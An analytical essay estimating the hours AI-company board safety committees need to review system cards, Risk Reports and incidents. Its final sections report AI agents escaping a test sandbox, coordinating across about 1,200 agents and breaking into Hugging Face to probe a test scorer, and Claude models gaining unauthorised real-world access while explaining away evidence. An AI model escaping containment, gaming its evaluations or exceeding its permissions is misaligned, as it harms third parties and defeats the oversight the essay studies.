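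People also slow down when they have to use what they read. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher, estimated in 1992 that college students read at about 300 words a minute when they only want to follow a text, 200 when they want to learn it and 138 when they want to memorise it. His figure for ordinary reading is higher than Brysbaert's, so the ratio between his speeds is more useful than the speeds themselves. If learning a text slows people to two-thirds of their ordinary speed, Brysbaert's average reader would learn at about 160 words a minute.

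Board Intelligence, which sells software and training for board papers, says directors can read up to 30 pages of these papers an hour. The company benefits when boards believe their papers are too long. But at 278 words a page, the average in the Opus 4.6 card, 30 pages an hour is 139 words a minute, which is close to the figure for learning.

A central reading speed of 140 words a minute, or 8,400 an hour, therefore seems reasonable. The estimate uses 238 words a minute for a fast reader and 100 for a slow one who takes notes, looks up terms and checks charts against the text. The central and slow speeds are assumptions, since none of this evidence comes from timing directors as they read a system card.

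A director's reading speed will vary between chapters. Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company and sits on Anthropic's safety committee, can probably read the pages on biological weapons faster than those on the model's internal workings. Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs OpenAI's committee, is likely to read the pages on internal workings faster. A committee with varied backgrounds could divide the reading by expertise, though each member would then rely on the others for the chapters they know least about.

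### The Opus 4.6 card at each depth

The Opus 4.6 card starts with a one-page abstract of about 250 words. After the contents list and an introduction, it devotes five pages to how the company decided to release the model. Capability benchmarks take 30 pages, everyday safeguards 27, honesty seven, and the model's safety as an agent ten. The alignment assessment, which looks for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage work, takes 68 pages. Model welfare takes eight. The safety framework's required tests on biological and other weapons, automated research and cyberattacks take 38 pages, and an appendix takes nine.

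The two chapters most relevant to catastrophic risk, on alignment and on the required tests, total 106 pages, half the card.

| What the director reads | Pages | Words | At 238 words a minute | At 30 pages an hour | At 100 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 1 | 250 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Abstract and release decision | 6 | 1,600 | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
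| The same, plus the two catastrophic-risk chapters | 112 | 31,000 | 2.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Full card | 213 | 59,000 | 4.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 9.9 hours |

The abstract is too short even for process oversight. It lists the kinds of test that Anthropic ran and states that the company deployed the model, but it omits who reviewed the evidence and who signed off. The five-page section on the release decision describes how three specialist teams wrote a capability report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. A director checking the procedure needs to read that section, which takes ten minutes at the central speed.

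Informed challenge takes about four hours because the director also reads the two long chapters. Together with the executive summary and the cyber chapter, which Anthropic now keeps separate, these chapters make up a similar share of later cards, at 48% for Opus 4.8, 43% for Opus 5 and about 47% for Fable 5.1. One half is therefore a fair central value of p for this depth.

Seven hours is a minimum for independent review. The card summarises the capability report and the internal criticism of it, and a director would want to read both in full. Anthropic also wrote a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not published the capability report, so the hours it would add are unknown.

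### What a director could skip

Seven hours seems too long to spend on the Opus 4.6 system card, because much of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The capabilities chapter reports scores on finance tasks and on questions about scientific charts. The safeguards chapter covers political bias and eating disorders, which are serious subjects but belong to another part of a board's work. The appendix ends with a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during one test.

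Even the alignment chapter has sections only loosely related to catastrophic risk, such as one on whether the model defers to governments in local languages. But skipping whole chapters is not entirely safe, because coding and biology scores are early signs of dangerous abilities. The four-hour figure for informed challenge already excludes most of the irrelevant chapters, so the irrelevant material is mainly a reason not to read the full card.

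These documents also repeat one another. Mowshowitz, who reviews them at length for his blog, wrote that he would skip whatever in the Fable 5 card had changed little from three very similar earlier cards. The February Risk Report has a 45-page sabotage chapter, and the headings in its main argument largely match those of the *Sabotage Risk Report* from earlier that month. If the text matches as closely as the headings do, a director who has read one could save about two hours by skimming the other.

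Risk Reports seem to repeat each other less than the cards do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that almost all of the August report was meaningfully new and admitted he had been wrong to doubt the value of the series. A director should probably spend less time on the cards and more on the Risk Reports.

Anthropic has made the reading easier by designing its system cards and Risk Reports to complement each other. The Opus 4.8 card has short sections on how the new model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. A director who knew the latest Risk Report could read just the executive summary, the summary of findings, the sections on what had changed, the update on alignment risk and the cyber chapter. These come to about 18 pages, or 35 minutes at the central reading speed.

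That would have been enough for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had concluded that the model did not advance its capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. But the Opus 4.8 card is longer than the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable model. A card's length is therefore a poor guide to how much time a director should spend on the release.

### What summaries leave out

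Reading only selected parts works well if the selection is sound. At these companies management writes the summaries, so the people who want to launch a model choose which findings a busy director sees first. Even if they hide nothing, a director can miss an important finding because they honestly thought it was too technical for the first page.

The Opus 4.6 card contains a clear example. Anthropic's safety framework at the time required stronger protections for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could do the job.

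Anthropic disclosed the survey of 16 people on pages 13 and 14 but left it out of the abstract. A director who read only the abstract would learn that the model was "well-aligned" and that a few worrying behaviours had not affected the decision to deploy it, and would have no reason to ask about the survey. A director who reached page 13 could ask how the company chose the 16 people, whether any of them had a stake in the launch, and what answer would have changed the decision.

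The next two pages include a section on the integrity of the evaluations under time pressure, which the abstract also leaves out. A board committee that can delay a launch should hear about this, since it can give the testers more time.

The omission in the Opus 4.8 summary is less serious. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons two days before it published the card. The body of the card prints the old and new wordings side by side, but the executive summary mentions neither. The company regards the change as a clarification that would not have altered its earlier conclusions. Its directors should already have known about it, because the board approves every change to the policy.

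Other summaries have been much franker. In the introduction to the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic admitted that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card reports that, during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low severity and could have left it for the body of the card. The same summary explains why the company raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low.

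It would be unfair to assume that management always hides bad news. The summaries have grown from about 250 words for Opus 4.6 to about 1,300 for Fable 5.1, which leaves less reason to omit an important finding. But a director can't tell whether a summary is complete without reading some of the material behind it.

A summary can also accurately report a conclusion that the full argument doesn't support. In the summary of its February Risk Report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as "very low". METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined the section behind that rating and some material that Anthropic had not published. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the conclusion, though METR may still have thought the risk was low for other reasons. By May, METR (2026)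 had issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

The section that METR criticised is five pages long. A director could read it in about 15 minutes and might well notice how little evidence it offers for a confident rating. She would be much less likely than METR's staff to work out what was missing, because they do this work professionally and had seen more than the published text. METR's review may have been the most efficient thing for her to read.

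Press coverage is an even less reliable filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report, and noted that most coverage had led with the new misalignment rating. The difference reflects what journalists chose to emphasize and is not evidence that the company's own summary was incomplete.

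These cases are better evidence for informed challenge than for independent review. The missing fact about Opus 4.6 was on page 13, and the weak argument about automated research took up five pages, so a director would not have needed to read a whole document for either. No published example seems to show a part-time generalist finding a serious problem deep in a card after the company's staff and outside testers had missed it. The lack of examples is weak evidence, because directors have little reason to publish such a discovery.

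Directors should therefore read the company's conclusions and the evidence immediately behind them, then read a few sections in full without letting management choose which ones. These random checks would take perhaps half an hour per card (an assumed figure) and would give the people writing the summaries a reason to be careful.

### Reading hours for each event

The table applies the central reading speed of 8,400 words an hour to each kind of event in the yearly count. Document lengths come from published documents where they exist, and the shares read at each depth are partly assumed.

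| Event | Length in words | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling-raising release | 69,000 | 0.2 h | 4.1 h | 8.2 h |
| Minor release | 53,000 | 0.1 h | 0.6 h | 6.3 h |
| Risk Report | 53,000 | 0.2 h | 5.1 h | 6.3 h |
| Framework revision | 9,500 | 0.1 h | 0.4 h | 1.1 h |
| Regular update or training decision | 3,000 (assumed) | 0.1 h | 0.4 h | 1.2 h |

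The card length used for ceiling-raising releases is the average for Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For minor releases, it is the average for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, none of which Anthropic considered more capable overall than the best model it already had. At the informed challenge level, the director reads half of the card for a ceiling-raising release, but only the equivalent of the 18 pages from the Opus 4.8 card for a minor release.

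A Risk Report is shorter than the material for a major release but takes longer to read at this depth, because nearly all of it concerns catastrophic risk and the director can skip much less. The figure assumes that the director reads four-fifths of the report, skipping the appendices (about an eighth of the February report) and some of the detail on older models.

The figures for framework revisions assume that the director reads a note of the changes, the changed passages and the text around them, or the whole policy, depending on the depth of review. The last row is the weakest estimate, because companies don't publish their quarterly updates or the papers behind a decision to restart training. It assumes a 3,000-word memo, plus 7,000 words of evidence for independent review.

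All these figures vary inversely with reading speed. At informed challenge, the 4.1 hours for a major release would fall to 2.4 for a director reading at 238 words a minute and rise to 5.8 for one reading at 100. Even the faster reader would need slightly more than the two hours the invented example allowed for this task.

Spending less time on minor releases is justified only if the company classifies its models correctly. At the level of informed challenge, a director spends three and a half hours less on a release that management calls minor, and she would miss most of the evidence that the label was wrong. If she can check only one thing about such a model, it should be the comparison with the most capable model whose risks the company has already analysed.

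## Briefing, questioning and deliberation

At the level of informed challenge, reading is half of a director's work on a major release. Management then briefs the committee, the directors ask questions, and staff may need to find more evidence before they can answer. The directors also need time without management before they decide and record their reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how long their directors spend on briefing, questioning and deliberation. Ordinary boards, which deal with each subject quickly, provide a low estimate of the hours needed. Part-time expert committees that judge the safety of reactors and drugs provide a high estimate.

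### The ordinary boardroom

Pantelides, in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, put the average board meeting at 3 hours 48 minutes with 11 agenda items, or about 21 minutes an item. The figures cover companies with a turnover above $100 million. Board Intelligence, a board-software vendor, collected them through meeting-cost calculators that companies use, so companies worried about long meetings are probably overrepresented. The time per item also varies widely, since a board can approve the last meeting's minutes in seconds and spend an hour on an acquisition.

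A 21-minute item has room for a ten-minute presentation and ten minutes of questions, or about a minute for each of nine directors. In that time, directors can confirm that staff ran the required tests and that nobody objected, but they have far too little time to find out how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous capability.

Pantelides also reports that the average board meets eight times a year and each committee five times. The central count is 23 to 26 events a year, so a safety committee that met five times would face about five events at each meeting.

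Boeing's board has moved far from that average. According to Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for its 2026 annual meeting, the board now has an Aerospace Safety Committee of five outside directors, which met 16 times in 2025. The audit committee met 11 times and the full board nine. Under its charter, the safety committee meets alongside regular board meetings and whenever its chair calls a meeting. If it met once alongside each of the nine board meetings, it met seven more times on other occasions.

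Boeing doesn't publish how long these meetings last. If each lasted two hours, the 16 meetings would take 32 hours a year, but directors also had what the company calls extensive discussions outside formal meetings. Boeing is the closest comparison for a frontier AI developer because its directors have the same legal duties and part-time role. One important difference is that a federal regulator also has to certify Boeing's aircraft.

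### Part-time experts who judge safety

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of American nuclear reactors for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members must be able to serve about 100 days a year, and the commission pays for no more than 130, according to its *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026). Assuming eight-hour days, 100 days is 800 hours.

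*Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) counted about ten full committee meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings a year. The workload may have fallen since a May 2025 executive order, described in PRIA's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, limited the committee to the minimum the law requires and to truly novel issues. But a year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still asking candidates for 100 days annually.

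One application gives a better idea of the time per decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) lists 11 subcommittee meetings over about two years, followed by a four-day meeting of the full committee. In the committee's transcript of one subcommittee session on the design, the meeting starts at 8:30 a.m. and reaches public comment after more than 200 pages, so a full day per subcommittee meeting is a fair assumption. Assuming also that the final report took two of the four days, a member who attended every session on the application spent 13 days, or about 100 hours, in meetings, plus reading time.

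The committee had already reviewed a less powerful version of the reactor, so members concentrated on the changes and divided the chapters among themselves. The committee says this cut the number of meetings by 70%, which implies about 40 meetings for the original design. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* puts the original application at 12,000 pages, more than fifty times the length of the Opus 4.6 system card.

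The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards works much faster on familiar material. Its *ACRS Guidance* (2025) gives a standard plant licence renewal half a day of presentations and questions at a full meeting, although a subcommittee still reviews the whole application first.

A company board could not copy most of this. The reactor committee's members have decades of specialist experience and support from the committee's own staff and consultants. They also have no business to oversee, and they advise a regulator that makes the final decision. A reactor may run for decades, so two years of review is easier to justify than it would be for a model that the developer might replace within months.

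Drug advisory committees work at a pace closer to that of an AI release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these panels of doctors, academics and others for advice on particular drugs. RAPS's *13 Keys to a Successful FDA Advisory Committee Meeting* tells companies to expect 45 to 90 minutes for their presentation and to aim for a briefing document of 100 to 150 pages. The whole meeting is much longer. The video page for *Public Meeting*, an FDA hearing about these committees, lists recordings of three drug committee meetings from 2022 and 2023, which run from 6 hours 58 minutes to 8 hours 21 minutes. This is a small sample, and the recordings may include breaks.

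Even these experts don't read everything. 3D Communications, a consultancy that advises companies on briefing documents, polled 340 former members in 2015. *The Debrief on Briefing Documents*, the firm's account of the poll, reports that 30% said they spent four hours or less on the company's and the FDA's papers combined, and 86% preferred documents under 100 pages. The four hours or so of reading in informed challenge therefore looks reasonable compared with what some members of an official expert panel do.

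Members of a drug committee hear two analyses of the same data, one from the company that wants approval and one from FDA staff. A director at an AI developer usually hears only one, unless outside testers come to the meeting. She also has to keep overseeing the company after the meeting, whereas the drug committee finishes its work on the product that day.

### From briefing to decision

The table gives the time one director spends on a ceiling-raising release after reading the papers. Every figure is an assumption, and the last column lists any evidence that guided it.

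| Step | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's briefing | 10 min | 45 min | 90 min | Drug companies get 45 to 90 minutes |
| Directors' questions | 10 min | 75 min | 150 min | An ordinary item, briefing included, gets 21 minutes |
| Follow-up evidence | None | 60 min | 240 min | None |
| Session without management | 5 min | 30 min | 120 min | None |
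| Decision and record | 5 min | 30 min | 120 min | Reactor committee's practice, loosely |
| Total | 0.5 h | 4 h | 12 h | |

If directors have read half the system card, management doesn't need to repeat it and can spend the 45 minutes on what has changed since the last major model, which results were close to a threshold and where staff disagreed. Outside testers should probably have part of the 90 minutes to themselves for independent review.

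A director's own habits affect questioning more than any other step. Some of the people Emche and colleagues interviewed complained that reactor committee members used up meetings on questions that interested them personally but had no bearing on safety. On a committee of four, one director doing this could easily take half of the 75 minutes. Emche and colleagues recommend sending staff a list of topics more than a week ahead, so that the right people attend with answers ready. The drawback for a board is that management can rehearse, and a director may learn more from how staff handle an unexpected question.

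Staff can answer some questions in a sentence but need a new test to answer others. The follow-up figures include only the time a director spends reading and discussing the answers, since staff produce them. These figures are the least certain in the table, but follow-up seems common. Kolter testified that information requests by OpenAI's committee had delayed models many times.

Directors can use the session without management to talk to safety staff with the chief executive out of the room, and then to discuss among themselves what they have heard. Boeing sets aside private sessions for its chief safety officer, chief engineer and others to speak directly to the safety committee. In five minutes, directors can ask the head of testing whether anyone objected to the launch, but they need longer to hear an honest account of a difficult disagreement.

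Recording a decision can take longer than making it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its views only in letters and reports, which are usually between 200 and 350 lines long. According to the committee, a lead member reads the draft aloud, and the whole committee then edits it line by line on a screen, a process it describes as arduous in its guidance. Staff and the applicant may correct only factual errors. A member who disagrees can attach comments.

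A short record would be enough for a safety committee. In half an hour, it could write down which evidence it relied on, what it asked management to do and whether anyone dissented. That record would help directors judge later whether the company had kept its promises. It would also help in court, where gaps in Blue Bell's minutes counted against its directors.

The totals fit the markers reasonably well. For process oversight, the briefing and questions together take about as long as one ordinary agenda item. Informed challenge takes three hours of meeting and an hour of follow-up, close to the half day for a standard reactor licence renewal. Independent review takes eight meeting hours, about as long as a full drug committee meeting. With reading included, one major release takes 0.7 hours for process oversight, 8.1 for informed challenge and 20.2 for independent review.

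When the staff's tests put a model just under a threshold, directors could spend forty minutes arguing only about where it really falls. Many experienced directors would say that three hours is too long for one launch because a good chair can settle a well-prepared question in forty minutes, which is a fair point about a model far below every threshold. If they are right and one hour of meeting is enough, informed challenge would take two hours after the reading instead of four.

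Other events need fewer steps or shorter ones.

| Hours after reading (all assumed) | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling-raising release | 0.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Minor release | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Risk Report | 0.4 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Framework revision | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Regular update | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Decision to pause, restart or shelve | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

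A Risk Report goes through the same steps as a major release, except that Anthropic's directors usually have no decision to make. At informed challenge, a minor release and a regular update each get one ordinary agenda item. A training decision gets half the time of a major release, because it usually concerns one problem and its fix.

### Why more members don't save time

It seems natural that nine directors should get through a safety decision faster than four. They can share out the reading, but every director who votes still has to hear the briefing, and they all share the same time for discussion. The length of a meeting, T, is roughly:

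T = B + n × s

B is the length of the briefing, n is the number of members, and s is each member's share of the discussion time, including the answers to her questions. At the informed challenge level, the briefing takes 45 minutes and the discussion takes 135, so each member of a four-person committee has about 34 minutes. The table compares that committee with a nine-member board.

| | Committee of four | Board of nine, same meeting length | Board of nine, same share each |
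|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 45 min | 45 min | 45 min |
| Discussion per member | 34 min | 15 min | 34 min |
| Length of meeting | 3 h | 3 h | 5 h 49 min |
| Hours for all directors together | 12 | 27 | 52 |

Every director on the larger board spends at least three hours. Either each director gets less than half the time to test management's case, or the meeting takes most of a day.

The last column exaggerates the problem, because directors don't need equal shares of the time. Every director benefits from the answer to a good question, and two directors will often want to ask the same one. A larger board is also more likely to include someone who understands biological weapons or computer security. A nine-member board would therefore probably need between three and six hours for a meeting with a similar depth of questioning.

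Dividing the work is also hard to keep up. The reactor committee's subcommittees are supposed to have three to six members, but Emche and colleagues found seven to nine members at each of seven subcommittee meetings in late 2022, about as many as the eight at a full committee meeting that October. Members presumably attended because they would later have to vote on the subject, and a director who is not on the safety committee might well attend its meetings on a controversial launch for the same reason.

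Some of the people interviewed for that report thought that having fifteen members, the legal maximum, hurt efficiency and good relations, and one said that a letter takes longer with fifteen opinions in it. A former chairman preferred nine or fewer. These views are consistent with the arithmetic, but they are opinions, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which published them, wants faster reactor licensing.

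With two members, as on Anthropic's committee, the same share of discussion would need a meeting of less than two hours. But only two people would be there to notice a weak argument, and if they disagreed there would be no majority.

### Learning enough to follow the answers

This time is useful only if a director can tell a good answer from a bad one. F in the formula is the number of hours she needs each year to learn how, before any decision arrives. No frontier AI developer is known to have published how many hours its directors spend on this learning, so the figures below are all assumptions.

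| Learning hours in a year | Process oversight | Informed challenge | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, spread over three years | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Technical teaching | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Talks with safety staff | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Outside research and reviews | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Induction covers how the company tests its models, what each threshold in the safety framework means and who can stop a release. The table spreads induction hours over an assumed three-year term, so a new director's first year is heavier than the annual figure suggests. At the informed challenge level, she would spend 46 hours on learning that year, 24 of them on induction.

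Experts still need induction. Some interviewees told Emche and colleagues that new members of the reactor committee learned about time management and conflicts of interest but had no formal training in their role. Their report recommends teaching new members the regulator's rules and taking them to see working reactors. For a director at an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a reactor visit would be an afternoon watching staff run a dangerous-capability test.

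Technical teaching works best shortly before a director needs it. For a new reactor technology, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggests a teaching session about two months before the formal review. If the session is held too early, the design may change or new members may join before the review. An AI safety committee could hold a similar session before reviewing a model with a new kind of capability or safeguard, although two months is a long time in a release schedule.

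A director who talks with safety staff learns what worries the people doing the tests, which formal papers may understate. OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams and receive reports on how models behaved after release. Every Boeing director visits production sites.

The hours a director needs depend heavily on their background. Boeing's safety committee includes a retired airline pilot, a former head of GE's aviation business and a former director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. They can start with harder questions than a retired banker could. Kolter and Christiano have the same advantage at OpenAI on machine learning, but perhaps not on biological weapons. For a director with no technical background, 30 hours is probably too few in the first year or two.

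Some of this knowledge lasts longer than the rest. A director who learns to ask whether testers tried hard enough, or whether the people who approved a result had a stake in it, can use those questions for her whole term. Details of particular tests and thresholds go out of date much sooner. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice, about three months apart. A director who had learned in January what the company's benchmark scores meant would have needed a new lesson in February, when Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cut-offs.

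Suppose the 24 hours of induction give a director all the detailed knowledge she needs. If half of it goes out of date each year, she needs 12 hours a year to stay current. If half goes out of date every six months and she catches up each time, she needs 24 hours a year. The 16 hours for technical teaching and outside research at informed challenge fall between these figures, but both rates are guesses.

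Expertise also goes out of date in reactor safety, though more slowly. Many of the people Emche and colleagues interviewed thought that decades-old experience was of little use for fast-moving subjects such as digital controls. A machine-learning expert who has been away from frontier models for even two years could be in a similar position.

### Late papers and short schedules

A director with plenty of hours over the year can still lack time for a particular decision. Pantelides reports that in Board Intelligence's research, 55% of respondents received their papers less than five working days before the meeting, and 20% rarely or never got them on time.

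If a director with another job can find one hour to read each working day, the 4.1 hours of reading that informed challenge requires for a major release will take her just over four working days. If the papers arrive three working days before the briefing, she can read about 25,000 words, roughly three-quarters of what she needs to read. Independent review would take more than eight working days of reading before the briefing and another four for the follow-up evidence.

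A director who receives the papers late could set aside a weekend to read them faster, but staff would still need time to answer her questions or run another test. If the launch is the morning after the meeting, the committee must either delay it or decide without the answer. Late papers therefore do the most damage to informed challenge and independent review, and less to checking the procedure, which requires only about ten minutes of reading.

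The expert committees ask for much more notice. Reactor staff are supposed to supply papers at least four weeks before a meeting, though Emche and colleagues heard that they often missed this deadline. The committee's calendar was so full that missing one meeting could delay an applicant by several months. The report still recommends postponing the meeting when papers are late, so that the delay and its cause go on the public record.

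Drug companies must submit briefing documents 22 working days before an FDA advisory committee meets, according to 3D Communications, but committee members may not get all of that time to read them. A former FDA official, writing for RAPS, says members have only days to get through a company's briefing book and assess years of data.

A rule requiring four weeks' notice would be hard to apply at an AI developer. In the central yearly count, each company releases one model a month, so briefing papers for the next model would arrive as directors were deciding on the current one. Limiting the rule to the four ceiling-raising releases would make it more realistic, but management would still have to hold a finished model for weeks while competitors launched theirs.

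Papers can arrive late even when staff act in good faith. Staff can't finish testing the final version of a model until it exists, so they often have to choose between sending directors complete results late and sending partial results early. A committee could ask for most of the evidence two weeks ahead, based on earlier versions, and then for a short note on what changed in the final tests. This would spread out the reading, but directors would have to watch for a late result that overturned the earlier ones.

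Who can agree to shorter notice also matters. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' guidance requires the lead member and the others most familiar with the subject to agree that they can still do a thorough review. OpenAI's committee could enforce a similar rule by delaying a release until it has read the papers. Anthropic's directors usually have no vote that late papers could rush, but the model may already be on sale by the time they have questions.

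Short schedules also deprive directors of outside criticism. Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA’s Public Meeting* objects that the public typically sees drug committee papers as little as two full business days before a meeting, and asks for five to seven. Outsiders generally see a system card only when the model is released, so a director who would have learned most from an independent expert's reading of it has to decide first.

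## Incident reviews and the weeks when work bunches up

Management can usually warn directors of a launch weeks ahead, but a safety failure happens without notice or a prepared agenda. The first account of it is often partly wrong, and it comes from the people whose conduct the directors may have to judge. Incident work therefore has its own term, I, in the formula.

### The breach at Hugging Face

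In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

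Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked the two events on 20 July and went public the next day. A member of its Safety and Security Committee therefore had, at best, about a day's notice of the link before the company's announcement.

The account of the incident then kept changing. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get the solutions to their test, and that one of them was an unnamed "pre-release model". A week later it added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also got into four accounts on other services. METR and Redwood concluded in late August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

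That last change affects the repairs, because a company can stop models from stealing answers by hiding the answers better, but a model that won't give up on an impossible task needs different tasks and different training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A director who had approved a repair plan in July would have had to reopen it in August.

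The outside investigators from METR had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices but made three visits because the first sets of data were incomplete. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of one agent.

### Judging the people who supply the facts

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. They rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed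 on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day.

Executives may also have had earlier warnings. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, based on messages seen by The New York Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such reports seriously but recognises a need to move faster.

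OpenAI can fairly say that the warnings look clearer in hindsight and that the agents used previously unknown flaws. A director could accept both points and still want to know who decided to carry on in June, and whether that person knew what the team had seen in May.

The published reports don't settle this. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals. It also set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it noted in the text. A director who had read all the reports might therefore still have to question the executives herself.

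Incidents can also lead to disputes about management. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. This is their account, and they acknowledge that others are circulating. But the committee relies on staff to report bad news, so it would be hard to let the executives who fired the three employees handle such a letter.

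### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in test environments run by a third party, which had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

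Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted the evaluations and most of the training, under new controls.

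It had not finished its in-depth analysis, however, and was still planning an independent review with METR. Restarting early is defensible if the controls would work whatever the cause turns out to be. A director would want to hear that argument from the people who made it, and to ask who was responsible for checking the third party's setup.

The August Risk Report revealed an older failure in the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A later automated search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

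Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. It also corrected its February Risk Report, changing its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. A director who read the whole report in February would not have caught the error, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Reading more beforehand can't replace the hours directors spend after a failure comes to light.

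### What the boards are known to have done

OpenAI has said the most about the committee's involvement. In its July notice, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls and their effects. In a statement that Fortune (2026) carried on 24 July, the company said the committee was overseeing the review. On 28 July it promised to go over the results with the committee and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. In the technical report, it said the investigation and the repairs had both been through its safety governance processes.

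None of these statements includes the date directors first heard of the breach, a question they asked, or a change they made. The technical report describes teams reporting regularly to executive leadership, which may mean the committee mostly heard from executives. Regular briefings are consistent with any of the three depths of oversight.

Anthropic's post of 31 August doesn't mention its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The filter gap could well be a policy breach that the company must promptly report to the board. If so, directors should have known about it in the spring. It is less clear whether the evaluation incidents had to be reported, because a contractor's mistake may be serious without breaching the policy. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and thought it should request one at least next time.

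### Hours for one serious incident

The documents on the Hugging Face breach total about 56,000 words, which is almost the length of the Opus 4.6 system card. The page counts come from Fortune (2026), and the word counts are again estimates based on 6.5 characters a word.

| Document | Pages | Characters | Words | Hours at the central speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July notice, with updates | Not measured | 10,287 | 1,600 | 0.2 |
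| OpenAI's technical report | 37 | 105,464 | 16,000 | 1.9 |
| METR and Redwood's report | 91 | 217,395 | 33,000 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's post of 26 August | Not measured | 33,820 | 5,200 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's post of 31 August | Not measured | 24,162 | 3,700 | 0.4 |

A director doing process oversight could read only OpenAI's August post. For informed challenge, she would spend about four hours reading the July notice, the technical report and half of the outside report. For independent review, she would spend 6.7 hours reading all four OpenAI-related documents and an assumed 3.3 hours on papers that outsiders never see, such as the record of who handled the June alert.

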